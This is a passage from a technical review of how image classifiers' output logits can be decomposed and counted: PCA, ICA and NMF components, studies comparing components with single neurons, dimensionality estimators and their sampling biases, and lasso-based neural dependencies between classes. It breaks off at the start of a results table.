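Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) requires both the patterns and their strengths to be zero or positive. Each image is then a sum of parts that cannot cancel one another, which rules out the contrast between beagles and snowploughs. Barez and colleagues note that the solution is unique if every pattern has at least one sufficiently pure example. In the snow example, these would be a dog without snow and snow without a dog. Standard NMF works on probabilities or normalised logits, but not on raw logits, which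 can be negative. A variant called semi-NMF allows negative entries in the patterns but not in their strengths.

In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (2020), Dey, Taylor and colleagues compared these methods on the activity of 28 artificial edge detectors. They built the detectors to differ in the spacing, angle and phase of the edges they responded to, so the correct answer was known. ICA found all three properties, PCA missed the angle, and NMF found none. The researchers suggest that PCA missed the angle because its components are perpendicular.

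They then tested PCA and ICA, with 16 components each, on the first two layers of GoogLeNet. An earlier study of individual neurons had led them to expect seven properties. ICA found all seven in both layers, while PCA found five in the first and six in the second. The evidence for ICA is modest, because the researchers judged by eye whether a component matched a property and knew which properties they expected. These layers also detect edges and colours, which have little in common with the 1,000 classes of the output layer.

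### PCA and ICA on GoogLeNet's outputs

Lu's 2015 study is the first detailed case of applying both methods to the output neurons. It used GoogLeNet and the older, simpler AlexNet, but reports only the GoogLeNet results because the two sets of results were similar. Lu recorded the outputs for the training images as both softmax probabilities and normalised logits. Standard ICA software needs the whole dataset at every step, so Lu used a version of ICA that learns from 500 images at a time.

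Lu first measured the kurtosis of every output neuron, since ICA cannot work on purely Gaussian data. It was positive for all 1,000 neurons with both kinds of output. For probabilities, this largely follows from the task. A neuron that outputs 1 for its own class and 0 for all others is active for one image in 1,000, which gives a kurtosis of about 995. The result shows that ICA is applicable but is not evidence that the network has independent visual features.

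By the same calculation, a pattern that is active for all 120 dog breeds and no other class has a kurtosis of only about 3.5, which suggests that ICA would favour single classes over broad groups if there were enough components. With far fewer than 1,000 components, ICA cannot isolate every class, so it groups them. Lu reduced the data to 200 principal components for most of the analysis and to 20 for a set of bar charts, and the broadest ICA components come from the reduction to 20.

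Those charts show how strongly each component involves three terriers (Border, Kerry blue and Irish) and three vehicles (trolleybus, minibus and sports car). PCA spreads each class over many components, whereas with ICA one component dominates for the terriers and another for the vehicles. Lu calls these two components "dog-ness" and "car-ness". Both analyses used softmax probabilities, which may have put PCA at a disadvantage. As in the four-class example, probabilities can produce nearly equal eigenvalues, which make PCA's axes nearly arbitrary.

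Plots of the classes along pairs of components support this explanation. When the outputs are probabilities, similar classes lie along straight lines under both PCA and ICA. These lines coincide with the axes under ICA but not under PCA, so PCA captures the structure without aligning its components to it. Most classes lie close to the origin in the probability plots, and they are more spread out with normalised logits.

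Lu also ranked the classes within single components. For each of four classes, the study selected the component with the largest value for that class and listed the next four classes in it:

| Selected class | Next classes under PCA | Next classes under ICA |
|---|---|---|
| mosque | shoji, trimaran, fire screen, aircraft carrier | barn, planetarium, dome, palace |
| killer whale | beaver, valley, otter, loggerhead | grey whale, dugong, leatherback turtle, sea lion |
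| Model T | strawberry, hay, electric locomotive, scoreboard | car wheel, tractor, disk brake, barn |
| zebra | tiger, chickadee, school bus, yellow lady's slipper | tiger, triceratops, prairie chicken, warthog |

The ICA lists are easier to name. The ICA list for mosque consists of large buildings, while the PCA list mixes a Japanese paper screen with two kinds of ship. The difference is smaller for zebra. But these are four hand-picked classes out of 1,000, and nobody measured how well people could name the components in general. The lists also show only the positive end of each component, whereas a principal component often contrasts two groups.

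### Visual similarity and WordNet

The components can also be used to measure how similarly the network represents two classes. Lu described each class by a list of its values in the 200 components and compared classes by the cosine of the angle between their lists. PCA and ICA gave the same results. This is unsurprising because ICA rotates the whitened principal components, and rotation preserves angles. Only the rescaling of the components could have changed the results.

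The network's nearest classes to Egyptian cat were mostly other cats, as in WordNet. The two measures differed for other classes. The network's nearest classes to mushroom were other fungi, such as bolete and agaric, while WordNet's were vegetables, such as cucumber and broccoli. The network's list for soccer ball included football helmet, which is far from it in WordNet. The network's list for red wine included wine bottle and goblet, while WordNet's included eggnog, espresso and meat loaf.

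The wine example suggests that the components reflect more than the appearance of the labelled object. Photographs of red wine usually show a glass or a bottle, so the network may link these classes because they occur together. A component that groups several classes could represent a similar shape, a common background or objects that often appear in the same picture. Looking at the images where the component is strongest and weakest can help to distinguish these possibilities.

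Lu applied the components to zero-shot learning, which means recognising classes that had no training images. The method linked the components to positions in WordNet and chose among 20,842 new classes. With 500 principal components, its first answer was right for 1.8% of images, compared with 1.4% for ConSE, the best earlier method in the comparison. This was a record in 2015 but is now only of historical interest. Using 500 random directions also gave 1.8%, so the principal components were not responsible for the improvement. With 100 dimensions, the components did help. The correct class was among the top 20 answers for 8.6% of images with PCA, compared with 5.2% with random directions.

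On the original 1,000 classes, the network's first answer was correct for 67.0% of images when PCA reduced the outputs to 100 dimensions, against 67.1% for the full network. Random directions did equally well. PCA was better at preserving the next-ranked answers, with the correct class among the top five for 84.6% of images, compared with 77.8% for random directions and 87.9% for the full network. This fits the idea that the main components carry information about which classes are similar.

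### Components or single neurons

Several studies have tested whether components explain a network's hidden layers better than single neurons do. The advantage of components could well be smaller in the output layer, where each neuron already has a known meaning.

Dey and colleagues, in the 2025 version of *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability*, compared principal components with individual neurons in AlexNet. They recorded each layer's activity, computed its principal components, and made a series of pictures showing what changes along each component or neuron. They showed 22 people each series twice, once in the correct order and once shuffled, and asked which version changed coherently from left to right. On average, people did better with components than with neurons in every layer. The largest differences were in the second convolutional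 layer and the first two fully connected layers, the second of which produces AlexNet's penultimate features. The test measures whether people can see a continuous change, which is easier than saying what the change means.

In the first fully connected layer, 42 principal components explained 80% of the variance, while explaining the same share took the 2,782 highest-variance neurons out of 4,096. PCA chooses components to maximize variance, so it was bound to need fewer of them, but the size of the gap shows that the neurons' activity is highly correlated. Ablation gives a fairer comparison because it measures the effect on accuracy. In most layers, removing the highest-variance components reduced accuracy more than removing the same number of highest-variance neurons, so these components also mattered for classification.

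Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues ran a larger study with NMF in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2024). They recruited 481 people, of whom 392 completed the experiments successfully. In each trial, participants saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron or an NMF pattern and nine that did not, then chose which of two further images belonged with the first group. For ResNet-50, they were right 83.5% of the time for NMF patterns and 78.8% for neurons.

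In some trials, people could answer without seeing which visual pattern mattered. If one group showed monkeys and the other did not, for example, they could simply recognise the animal. When Colin and colleagues matched the categories of the two groups, the gap in ResNet-50 widened to 85.1% against 76.2%. In VGG16, an older network, it was 81.5% against 77.1%. Accuracy rose with layer depth in both networks for NMF patterns, but showed no significant trend for neurons.

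For each neuron, the researchers in this study took the 300 images that activated it most, fitted ten NMF patterns to the layer's activity on those images, and selected one. They did not get the patterns by decomposing a whole layer. NMF suited these layers because their activations are never negative, whereas logits can be.

Recent work on ICA is mainly on language models. Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, argue that ICA had a poor reputation partly because standard software fails on language-model activations. On GPT-2 Small, the usual procedure reached a stable solution for only two of the model's 12 layers. This rose to ten layers after they scaled each activation vector to length 1 and accepted solutions in which 95% of the components had stabilised. ICA's components were consistently better than PCA's for detecting concepts from a few components. They were also competitive with sparse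 autoencoders, networks that describe activity as a sum of a few patterns from a large learned set.

Barez and colleagues consider it an open question whether ICA is just a simple baseline or a method with much unused potential. Nobody has shown that the improved procedure helps with image classifiers' outputs. For logits, scaling every row to length 1 would remove the overall size of an image's response, as using normalised logits does.

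In the conference poster *Learning dynamics reveal the natural basis of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2026) examined which directions a network learns first. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet, computed the principal components of the finished network's activity, and projected activity from earlier stages of training onto them. The components with the most variance were almost fully developed after one epoch, while some of those with less variance did not settle until the last epochs. Individual neurons showed no clear division into early-developing and late-developing groups.

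Chen and Bonner conclude that components are the natural unit of analysis. The result agrees with Malashin and colleagues' finding that ResNet-50 learns broad groups of classes within a few epochs, but it doesn't show that each component corresponds to one visual property. If a network learns a subspace early, any set of axes within it will appear early too.

The mathematical model in *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) assumes that class probabilities are the softmax of weighted sums of hidden variables, such as size or fur length. If the penultimate layer is wide enough, a network that minimises cross-entropy perfectly has logits equal to these weighted sums, apart from a shift shared by all classes. PCA on the logits could then find the subspace that the variables span, but not necessarily the variables themselves. If the layer is too narrow, the best solution is generally nonlinear,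 which distorts the variables.

A single penultimate neuron matches a single variable only under further conditions. Zhou and Klindt prove the match for the case where variables and activations are never negative, large activations are penalized, and there are exactly as many neurons as variables. In simulations, networks with non-negative activations converged to one neuron per variable, while networks without this constraint learned mixtures of variables. The output neurons do not meet these conditions, since logits can be negative. PCA is therefore a sound way to find the output layer's main subspace, and ICA can then be used to search it for axes that are easier to name.

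## Counting the components

PCA on 1,000 logits returns up to 1,000 components, and different ways of counting the ones that matter can give very different answers for the same network. Suppose one component carries half the variance and the other 999 share the rest equally. The participation ratio, an effective number of components, is then about 4. A similar measure based on entropy gives about 63, and explaining 90% of the variance takes 801 components. All three numbers are correct, but they describe different properties of the eigenvalues.

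### Counts from the eigenvalues

The simplest method is to add up the explained variance from the largest component downwards and stop at a chosen share, often 90%. The result is the number of values per image that an analyst must keep to reconstruct the logits with a given mean squared error. The share is arbitrary, and a small change in it can change the count greatly. In the nearly collapsed network described earlier, a pattern separating two groups of 500 classes accounted for about 91% of the variance, so one component is enough to reach 90%, but reaching 95% takes about 440.

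The participation ratio needs no threshold. With λᵢ for the eigenvalues, it is:

PR = (Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ²

If D eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio is D. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* that adding one tiny eigenvalue barely changes the ratio but raises the rank (the number of non-zero eigenvalues) by one. The dog, wolf and car neurons in the first section had eigenvalues of 7, 1 and 1, so their participation ratio is 81/51, or about 1.6. A program can compute the ratio without finding the eigenvalues, because the sum of the eigenvalues equals the sum of the neurons' variances, and the sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of all squared entries in the covariance matrix.

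Squaring gives the largest eigenvalues most of the influence, so the participation ratio measures how concentrated the variance is. It is less useful for deciding how many components to keep. Chun and colleagues cite a finding that a number of components equal to the participation ratio typically explains 70–80% of the variance, but in the opening example the four largest components explain just over 50%.

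The entropy-based effective rank gives small components more weight. It first divides each eigenvalue by the total, pᵢ = λᵢ / Σⱼ λⱼ, and then takes the exponential of the entropy:

effective rank = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

This also equals D for D equal eigenvalues, and it is never smaller than the participation ratio. For dog, wolf and car it is about 2.0.

Papers use the name "effective rank" for different formulas. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026), a study of language models, calculates the shares from squared singular values, which gives the formula above. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* uses the singular values without squaring them. In the opening example, that raises the result from 63 to 927. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* uses a smoothed count of directions, by which most layers of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 have an effective rank close to zero, whereas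 the participation ratio and the entropy-based rank cannot fall below 1.

Another option is the numerical rank, the number of singular values above a chosen fraction of the largest. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Rank Diminishing in Deep Neural Networks*, use it because even slight random noise gives almost any matrix full rank. The result depends on the cut-off. In the opening example, the 999 small singular values are each about 3% of the largest, so the numerical rank is 1,000 with a cut-off of 1% and one with a cut-off of 5%.

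The next table compares three of these measures on four made-up sets of 1,000 eigenvalues. In the last row, the kth eigenvalue is the first divided by k.

| Eigenvalues | Participation ratio | Entropy-based rank | Components for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 1,000 | 1,000 | 900 |
| One with half the variance, 999 equal | 4 | 63 | 801 |
| Two-group network | 1.2 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3, ... | 34 | 180 | 473 |

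The two-group network has the lowest counts in every column but still distinguishes all 1,000 classes, so a low count does not mean that a network represents few classes.

### Sampling noise

The measured eigenvalues also depend on the number of images. If 1,000 outputs were independent and each had a true variance of 1, every true eigenvalue would be 1. But in a finite sample, some outputs correlate by chance. PCA finds the directions of largest variance, which reflect these chance correlations, so the largest measured eigenvalues are too large and the smallest are too small.

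For large tables of independent values, the Marchenko–Pastur law gives the range of the measured eigenvalues:

λ± = σ²(1 ± √(m/n))²

Here m is the number of outputs, n is the number of images, and σ² is the true variance of each output. The next table applies this to 1,000 outputs, each with a variance of 1. The last column shows the measured participation ratio, which would be 1,000 with unlimited images.

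| Images | Smallest eigenvalue | Largest eigenvalue | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,281,167 (full training set) | 0.94 | 1.06 | 999 |
| 50,000 (validation set) | 0.74 | 1.30 | 980 |
| 1,300 (one class, training) | 0.015 | 3.5 | 565 |
| 50 (one class, validation) | 12 (smallest above zero) | 30 | 47 |

With 1,300 images of one class, the largest eigenvalue is more than 200 times the smallest, even though the data have no structure. An analyst who plotted these eigenvalues could easily mistake the steep decline for a property of the network.

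Counting the eigenvalues above the upper end of the range shows how many components stand out from chance correlations. With 50,000 images and an average variance of 1, the count is one in the opening example and about 100 for eigenvalues proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The count tends to rise with the number of images, because weak components are hard to distinguish from noise in a small sample. If all other directions have a variance of 1, a component's eigenvalue rises above the range only when its true variance exceeds 1 + √(m/n), which is 1.14 for 50,000 images and 1.88 for 1,300.

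Real logits do not meet the assumptions of this law. Some neurons vary more than others, and a neuron with high variance can produce a component above the limit without correlating with any other neuron. Shuffling each neuron's logits across images, as described earlier, gives a noise range that fits the neurons' actual variances. A dominant component causes a different error, because it raises the average variance from which the analyst calculates the range. In the opening example, the average is 1, but the 999 small components each have a variance of about 0.5, so their noise range is 0.37 to 0.65. An additional component with a variance of 0.8 would be real but fall below the limit of 1.30 calculated from the average. The analyst can avoid this error by removing the dominant component and calculating the range again.

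Ettori's master's thesis, *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* (2026), uses the Marchenko–Pastur range to compress networks. The method keeps the components of a layer's activity whose eigenvalues lie outside the range, projects the network onto them, and retrains it to recover its accuracy. Ettori describes these eigenvalues as carriers of causal information. But an eigenvalue above the range shows only that neurons vary together, not that the component affects the classifier's answers.

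Chun and colleagues derive how sampling affects the participation ratio. With P images and Q recorded neurons, the approximate relation is:

1/PR(measured) ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/PR(true)

The formula includes the term 1/Q because neuroscientists usually record only some of the neurons in a brain region. With a classifier, we can record every output neuron, so this term drops out. If the logits within a class have a true participation ratio of 50, then 50 images give a measured value of about 25, and 1,300 images give about 48. Classes with different numbers of images could therefore have different measured values even if their true participation ratios are the same.

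The sum of squared eigenvalues depends on how similar the responses to different images are. The bias arises because the usual calculation also compares each image with itself, which always gives a perfect match. With 50 images, one comparison in 50 is between an image and itself. Chun and colleagues remove these comparisons and provide a version of the calculation for cases where all the neurons are known. On brain recordings and the activity of a language model, their estimates stayed the same as the number of samples changed. A small bias remains because the estimate is a ratio of two quantities.

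Analysing the 1,000 class means separately creates the opposite bias. Each mean comes from a limited number of images, so it contains some random error, which adds a little variance in every direction. Suppose the true class means vary in ten directions with a variance of 10 each, and the logits within each class vary independently with a variance of 5. Averaging 50 images per class reduces this within-class variance to 0.1 per direction, but over 1,000 directions it adds up to 100, which equals the total variance of the true class means. The measured participation ratio is then nearly 40, although the true value is 10.

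*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes the same problem with averaged activity in language models, where the variance behind this error differed by a factor of 700 between training runs. It corrects for this by splitting the data into two halves, averaging each half separately, and calculating the covariance between the two sets of averages. The errors in the two halves are independent, so they tend to cancel. For ImageNet class means, each half could contain 25 validation images per class.

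### Nearest-neighbour dimension

The intrinsic dimension of a dataset is roughly the smallest number of variables that describe the data without much loss. It is meant to count the underlying variables, such as the angle of the Ferris wheel rider, even when the data lie on a curved surface. *Lizard Brain*, a paper on the structure of complex datasets, notes that the term has no agreed mathematical definition.

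Facco, d’Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, introduced an estimator that uses only each point's two nearest neighbours. For logits, each point is an image, and the distance between two images is the length of the difference between their logit vectors. The method works as follows:

1. Calculate the distance between every pair of points.
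2. For each point, find the distance r₁ to its nearest neighbour and r₂ to its second nearest.
3. Calculate the ratio μ = r₂/r₁ for each point.
4. Sort the N ratios from smallest to largest, and assign the value F = i/N to the one in position i.
5. Plot −ln(1 − F) against ln μ and fit a straight line through the origin. Its slope is the estimated dimension d.

The estimator works because a point's second-nearest neighbour tends to be only slightly farther away than its nearest when there are many dimensions. The median ratio of the two distances is 2 on a line, 1.41 on a plane, 1.07 in ten dimensions and 1.04 in twenty.

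The formula in step 5 comes from comparing two regions around a point, the ball that reaches to its nearest neighbour and the shell from there to its second neighbour. In d dimensions, the ball's volume is proportional to r₁ᵈ and the shell's to r₂ᵈ − r₁ᵈ. If points are spread evenly in this small region, the two volumes are independent and follow the same exponential distribution. The shell's volume divided by the ball's is μᵈ − 1, and the ratio of two such volumes exceeds x with probability 1/(1 + x). The probability that r₂/r₁ exceeds μ is therefore μ⁻ᵈ, which gives F = 1 − μ⁻ᵈ and −ln(1 − F) = d ln μ. The density of the points cancels out, so it can vary across the dataset.

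A few very large ratios can distort the fit, so Facco and colleagues leave out the largest 10%. On 2,500 points from a 20-dimensional distribution with many outliers, this raised the estimate from 6.1 to 22.2. For a 14-dimensional cube, it changed the estimate only from 14.1 to 13.9. Duplicate images must also be removed beforehand, because they make r₁ zero.

The estimated dimension depends on the scale at which one looks at the data. Recanatesi, Advani and colleagues (2019), in *Dimensionality compression and expansion in Deep Neural Networks*, compare this to a sheet of paper, which is three-dimensional at the scale of its molecules but two-dimensional for someone writing on it. Facco and colleagues tested the effect with 50,000 points on a plane, moved slightly by noise in 20 other directions. Random subsets of about 1,000 points gave the correct dimension of 2. With more points, the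 estimate rose because neighbours were close enough for the noise to affect the distances between them.

One recommendation is to repeat the estimate of intrinsic dimension on smaller and smaller subsets and look for a range of sizes over which it stays constant. *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification* (Di Noia, Macocco and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes a way to choose the neighbourhood size from the data.

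### Measurements on pretrained networks

In *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019) applied the two-neighbour estimator to 14 networks trained on ImageNet: AlexNet, eight versions of VGG and five ResNets. They used 500 images from each of seven large classes, estimated the dimension of each class, and averaged the results. In the VGG networks and ResNets, the dimension rose to between 100 and 120 in the first half of the network, then fell steadily to its lowest value, often around ten, in the output layer.

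Ansuini and colleagues consider ten a natural value, because ten yes-or-no variables can distinguish 1,024 classes. But this argument concerns images of all classes, while the estimates came from one class at a time. A classifier also doesn't need ten dimensions to distinguish 1,000 classes, because class means can lie around a circle, which has an intrinsic dimension of one, as an earlier section showed. The agreement between the estimates and this value may therefore be a coincidence.

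To compare networks, the researchers took about 2,000 training images from all classes and measured the dimension of the penultimate features. It ranged from about 12 for ResNet-152 to 25 for AlexNet. Networks with a lower dimension were more accurate on the test set. The correlation between dimension and top-5 error, the share of images whose correct class is not among the five highest-ranked answers, was 0.94 across all the networks and 0.99 among the five ResNets. The sample is small, and the more accurate networks also differ in depth and design, so this does not show that reducing the dimension would improve a network. Estimates above about 20 are likely too low, so the AlexNet value is a lower bound.

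PCA gave a much higher count. In VGG-16, the penultimate features had an intrinsic dimension of about 18 but needed about 200 principal components to explain 90% of the variance. Ansuini and colleagues scaled the features to equal variance but report similar results without scaling. To test whether curvature could explain the gap, they generated artificial Gaussian data with the same covariances, and therefore the same principal components. These data fill a flat subspace, and their estimated intrinsic dimension was about a hundred times higher than that of the real features and grew with the number of points. The real features must therefore have structure that the covariance matrix does not capture, probably because they lie on a curved surface.

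The PCA counts also followed a similar pattern across the layers of a trained and an untrained VGG-16. The intrinsic dimension stayed almost constant across the layers of the untrained network, so training caused its rise and fall in the trained one. Recanatesi and colleagues found a similar rise and fall within classes in two small networks, one trained on CIFAR-10 and the other on the clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST. They used two other estimators, one for small distances and one for large ones. Training lowered the small-scale dimension in the final layers of both networks, but it raised the large-scale dimension in every layer of the CIFAR-10 network.

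*The Local Dimension of Deep Manifold* used a very different procedure to get its figure of 1,000 dimensions for an output layer. It took pictures that VGG19 classified with more than 99% confidence and made thousands of slightly altered copies of each, for example by adding noise to the pixels. It then calculated the singular values of the network's responses and looked for a point where one singular value was more than 100,000 times the next. In the two layers before the output, this drop came after about 1,500 to 2,200 of the 4,096 possible directions. The output layer had no such drop, so by the study's rule its dimension was the full 1,000.

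A ratio of 100,000 between singular values is a ratio of 10 billion between variances, so this result is weak evidence of how many components matter. The method also measures how the logits respond to small changes in one picture, not how the logits differ between pictures. The layer before the output had at least 1,500 dimensions by the same method, so small changes could reach all 1,000 output directions.

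Feng and colleagues counted the components that a network needs for its answers. They projected the penultimate features onto their largest principal components and found the smallest number that preserved 95% of the original accuracy on ImageNet:

| Network | Penultimate features | Components needed |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 149 |
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 131 |
| GluMixer-24 | 384 | 199 |
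| ResMLP-S24 | 384 | 196 |
| Swin-T | 768 | 344 |
| ViT-T | 192 | 109 |

Although ResNet-50 has four times as many features as ResNet-18, it needs slightly fewer components, so layer width alone does not determine the count. Feng and colleagues treat these numbers as estimates of the features' intrinsic dimension. Lu's experiment with GoogLeNet suggests caution, because reducing the outputs to 100 random directions preserved the network's top predictions as well as reducing them to 100 principal components did. A network can therefore stay accurate after a large reduction even if the data occupy many more directions than the analyst keeps.

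These studies differ in the layer, the images and the definition of a component:

| Study | Layer | Criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ansuini and colleagues | output, one class at a time | distances to two neighbours | about 10 |
| Ansuini and colleagues | penultimate, VGG-16 | distances to two neighbours | about 18 |
| Ansuini and colleagues | penultimate, VGG-16 | 90% of variance | about 200 |
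| Feng and colleagues | penultimate, ResNet-50 | 95% of accuracy | 131 |
| *The Local Dimension of Deep Manifold* | output, copies of one picture | drop in singular values | 1,000 |

The 90% and 95% counts describe the penultimate features and may not hold for the logits. The output weights amplify some feature directions and shrink others, so the logits could need more or fewer components to reach the same share of variance. Only the neighbour-based estimate of about ten and the local dimension of 1,000 describe the output layer, and neither is a count of its main principal components over all classes.

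Results about the earlier layers also seem to conflict. Feng and colleagues prove that the dimension of the data cannot rise from one layer to the next, because a smooth function cannot create new independent directions. Yet the estimates of Ansuini and colleagues rise in the first half of the network. One of their experiments suggests an explanation. They changed the overall brightness of each handwritten digit in MNIST by a large random amount. This added a variable, but the estimated dimension of the pictures fell from about 13 to 3, because brightness now dominated the distances between pictures. A network trained on these pictures still classified about 98% correctly, and the estimate rose in its early layers. Those layers probably reduced the effect of brightness, so the estimator could detect variation that was already in the pictures.

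Effective rank can also rise within a network. *Transforming Rank* (2026) examines the matrix that describes how small changes in a network's input affect later layers. Ordinary layers lower this matrix's effective rank, but skip connections, which add a layer's input to the output of a later layer, restore it. In networks such as ResNets, whose skip connections span several layers, the effective rank can therefore fall and rise repeatedly. This is compatible with the proof by Feng and colleagues, which concerns the exact number of independent directions, not how evenly the variation is spread among them.

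### Slowly decaying spectra

Choosing a number of components would be easy if the eigenvalues fell sharply at some point. Ansuini and colleagues found no clear gap in the eigenvalues of the penultimate features in any of their networks, so any cut-off is partly arbitrary. They took the lack of a gap as a sign of curvature, but it is weak evidence, because data in a flat subspace can also have eigenvalues that decline smoothly.

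Brain research provides stronger evidence that such spectra exist. In *Universal Scale-Free Representations in Human Visual Cortex*, Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner (2024) analysed brain scans of people who each saw about 10,000 photographs several times. The variance of the components followed a power law over almost four orders of magnitude of rank, falling by a constant factor each time the rank increased tenfold. The researchers conclude that the dimensionality of these responses is ill-defined, because estimates of it largely reflect how many pictures and recording channels a study used.

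A classifier's logits may not behave in the same way. If they did, the number of components needed would depend heavily on how steeply the eigenvalues decline. With 1,000 eigenvalues proportional to 1/k, where k is the rank, it takes 224 components to explain 80% of the variance, 473 for 90% and 688 for 95%. If the eigenvalues are proportional to 1/k^1.6, close to the rate that Gauthaman and colleagues measured in one participant, 23 components are enough for 90%. The researchers warn that the measured rate depends on the statistical method.

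The count also depends on the size of the layer. For eigenvalues proportional to 1/k, increasing the number of outputs from 1,000 to 10,000 raises the number of components needed for 90% of the variance from 473 to about 3,760, but raises the participation ratio only from 34 to 58. The count has a fixed upper limit in a classifier with 1,000 classes, unlike in a brain recording, which could always include more neurons. Layer size would still affect comparisons between classifiers with different numbers of classes.

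Gauthaman and colleagues separated real variance from noise by finding the components on one set of pictures and measuring their variance on another. An analyst could do the same with logits by splitting the images in half. If the outputs were independent with a variance of 1, every component would have a variance close to 1 in the second half, whereas PCA on a single sample would show a misleading decline. When individual components are too weak to measure reliably, averaging the variance over groups of neighbouring ranks can still show how the spectrum continues.

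## Predicting one output neuron from a few others

PCA describes the logits using patterns that span the whole output layer. Another way to look for redundancy is to predict one output neuron's logit from the logits of a few others. If the prediction is accurate, the neuron carries little information beyond what those others carry. The result is also easier to interpret than a principal component, because every predictor is a named class.

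*Neural Dependencies Emerging from Learning Massive Categories* reports that such predictions work in several ImageNet networks. It appeared as a preprint in 2022 and at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2023, and is largely by the same group as the study of rank in the previous section. In its opening example, a weighted sum of the logits for ostrich, bittern and a few other classes replaces the macaw logit of a ResNet-50 with almost no loss of accuracy. The researchers call such a relation a neural dependency.

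### Definition

Class i has a neural dependency on k other classes if there are fixed, non-zero weights θⱼ for which

Pr(|zᵢ − Σⱼ θⱼzⱼ| < ε) > 1 − δ

The sum runs over the k classes, where k must be far smaller than the total number of classes. Both ε and δ must be far smaller than 1. For example, if ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the weighted sum must be within 0.1 of the true logit for more than 99% of images.

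The formula has no constant term, and the researchers deliberately do not centre the logits. They reason that if a class needs no constant, nearly all of its logit comes from the other classes.

### The covariance lasso

There are about 41 billion ways to choose four predictors from 999 classes, so trying them all is impractical. The paper instead finds the weights by solving one problem, the covariance lasso:

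minimise E[(zᵢ − Σⱼ θⱼzⱼ)²] + λ Σⱼ |θⱼ|

E is the average over images, and the sum now runs over all 999 other classes. The first term is the mean squared error of the prediction. The second penalises large weights, with strength λ (not an eigenvalue here). The error depends on the images only through the average products E[zᵢzⱼ], which are covariances without centring, hence the name.

The penalty produces many weights of exactly zero. For a single predictor whose logit has an average square of c and an average product of b with the target, the best weight without a penalty is b/c. With the penalty, it is (b − λ/2)/c if b is greater than λ/2, and zero if b lies between −λ/2 and λ/2. In the first section's example, with centred logits, wolf had a variance of 4 and a covariance of 3 with dog. The wolf weight is therefore 0.75 for λ = 0, 0.5 for λ = 2, and zero from λ = 6 upwards. A penalty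 on the squared weight would give b/(c + λ), which shrinks as λ grows but never reaches zero.

With many predictors, a class's weight stays at zero if the average product of its logit and the remaining error is smaller than λ/2 in absolute value. For example, once the prediction of husky includes malamute, other sled dogs may improve it too little to get nonzero weights. The penalty also shrinks the nonzero weights, but an analyst can undo this by refitting the chosen classes without the penalty.

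The researchers conjecture a simpler rule, that class j gets no weight if its average product with the target itself is below λ/2 in size. They tested this on one target class in each of four networks, where it was seldom wrong. It can fail when one predictor corrects another. Suppose the snowplough logit has a variance of 1, a covariance of 1 with wolf and none with dog. The best unpenalised prediction of dog is then wolf minus snowplough, because the subtraction removes the part of the wolf logit that comes from snow. The mean squared error is 1, compared with 1.75 using wolf alone. A λ above 1.2 reduces snowplough's weight to zero, so a strong penalty favours classes that rise and fall with the target.

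### The link to the eigenvalues

Without the penalty, the eigenvalues determine how small the error can be. Let M be the matrix of average products E[zᵢzⱼ], with eigenvalues sₖ and eigenvectors qₖ. If θ lists all the weights, with −1 in position i, the mean squared error is θᵀMθ.

Writing θ as a sum of eigenvectors with strengths aₖ turns the error into Σₖ sₖaₖ². The entry of −1 in position i requires Σₖ aₖqₖᵢ = −1, where qₖᵢ is the ith entry of qₖ. Under this condition, the error is smallest when each aₖ is proportional to qₖᵢ/sₖ, which gives

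smallest error = 1 / Σₖ (qₖᵢ² / sₖ)

The squared entries qₖᵢ² add up to 1 and measure how much of neuron i's axis lies along each eigenvector. The smallest error is therefore a weighted harmonic mean of the eigenvalues, which is dominated by the small ones. If a tenth of the axis lies along an eigenvector with an eigenvalue of 0.01, the error is at most 0.1, however large the other eigenvalues are. The entries of such an eigenvector give a weighted sum of the logits that is close to zero for nearly every image, and setting this sum to zero and solving for zᵢ gives the prediction.

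In the dog, wolf and car example, half of the dog axis lies along the component with an eigenvalue of 7 and half along one with an eigenvalue of 1. The formula therefore gives an error of 1/(0.5/7 + 0.5/1) = 1.75 for predicting dog from wolf alone. The dog logit has a variance of 4, so about 44% of its variance remains unexplained.

A small error means little if the logit is always close to zero, so the paper's appendix also divides the error by the logit's average square. The researchers could not calculate the smallest error for most classes because they used a ratio of determinants, which is numerically unstable when some eigenvalues are tiny. Ordinary regression, tested on images not used in the fit, would avoid this problem.

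### Hundreds of classes or four

The formula lets the prediction use all 999 other classes, which makes it trivially easy in a narrow network. A ResNet-18 computes its logits from 512 features, so any 513 logits (one for each feature and one for the constants in the output layer) will normally determine the other 487 exactly. For ViT-S, 385 are enough. The new claim is that three or four logits can predict another one closely.

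The paper's theory shows that the error changes continuously with λ, so if the smallest possible error is tiny, the error is still small for a small enough λ. But a small λ may leave hundreds of non-zero weights, so the theory does not prove that a few other neurons are enough to predict one accurately.

In the idealised ResNet-18 described earlier, the class vectors are spread evenly over 512 directions and the cosines between them are about 0.03. Four randomly chosen classes therefore explain about 0.4% of a logit's variance, and the four most similar ones explain only a few per cent. If four classes explain much more than this in a real network, it is probably because the network responds to some classes in similar ways.

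### Results on four networks

The researchers tested official pretrained versions of ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and the transformers Swin-T and ViT-S. They used scikit-learn's lasso with settings that correspond to λ = 0.5 for Swin-T and λ = 5 for the others. They predicted some logits from other logits in the same network and some from the logits of a different network.

| Target | Source of the predictors | Largest weights |
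|---|---|---|
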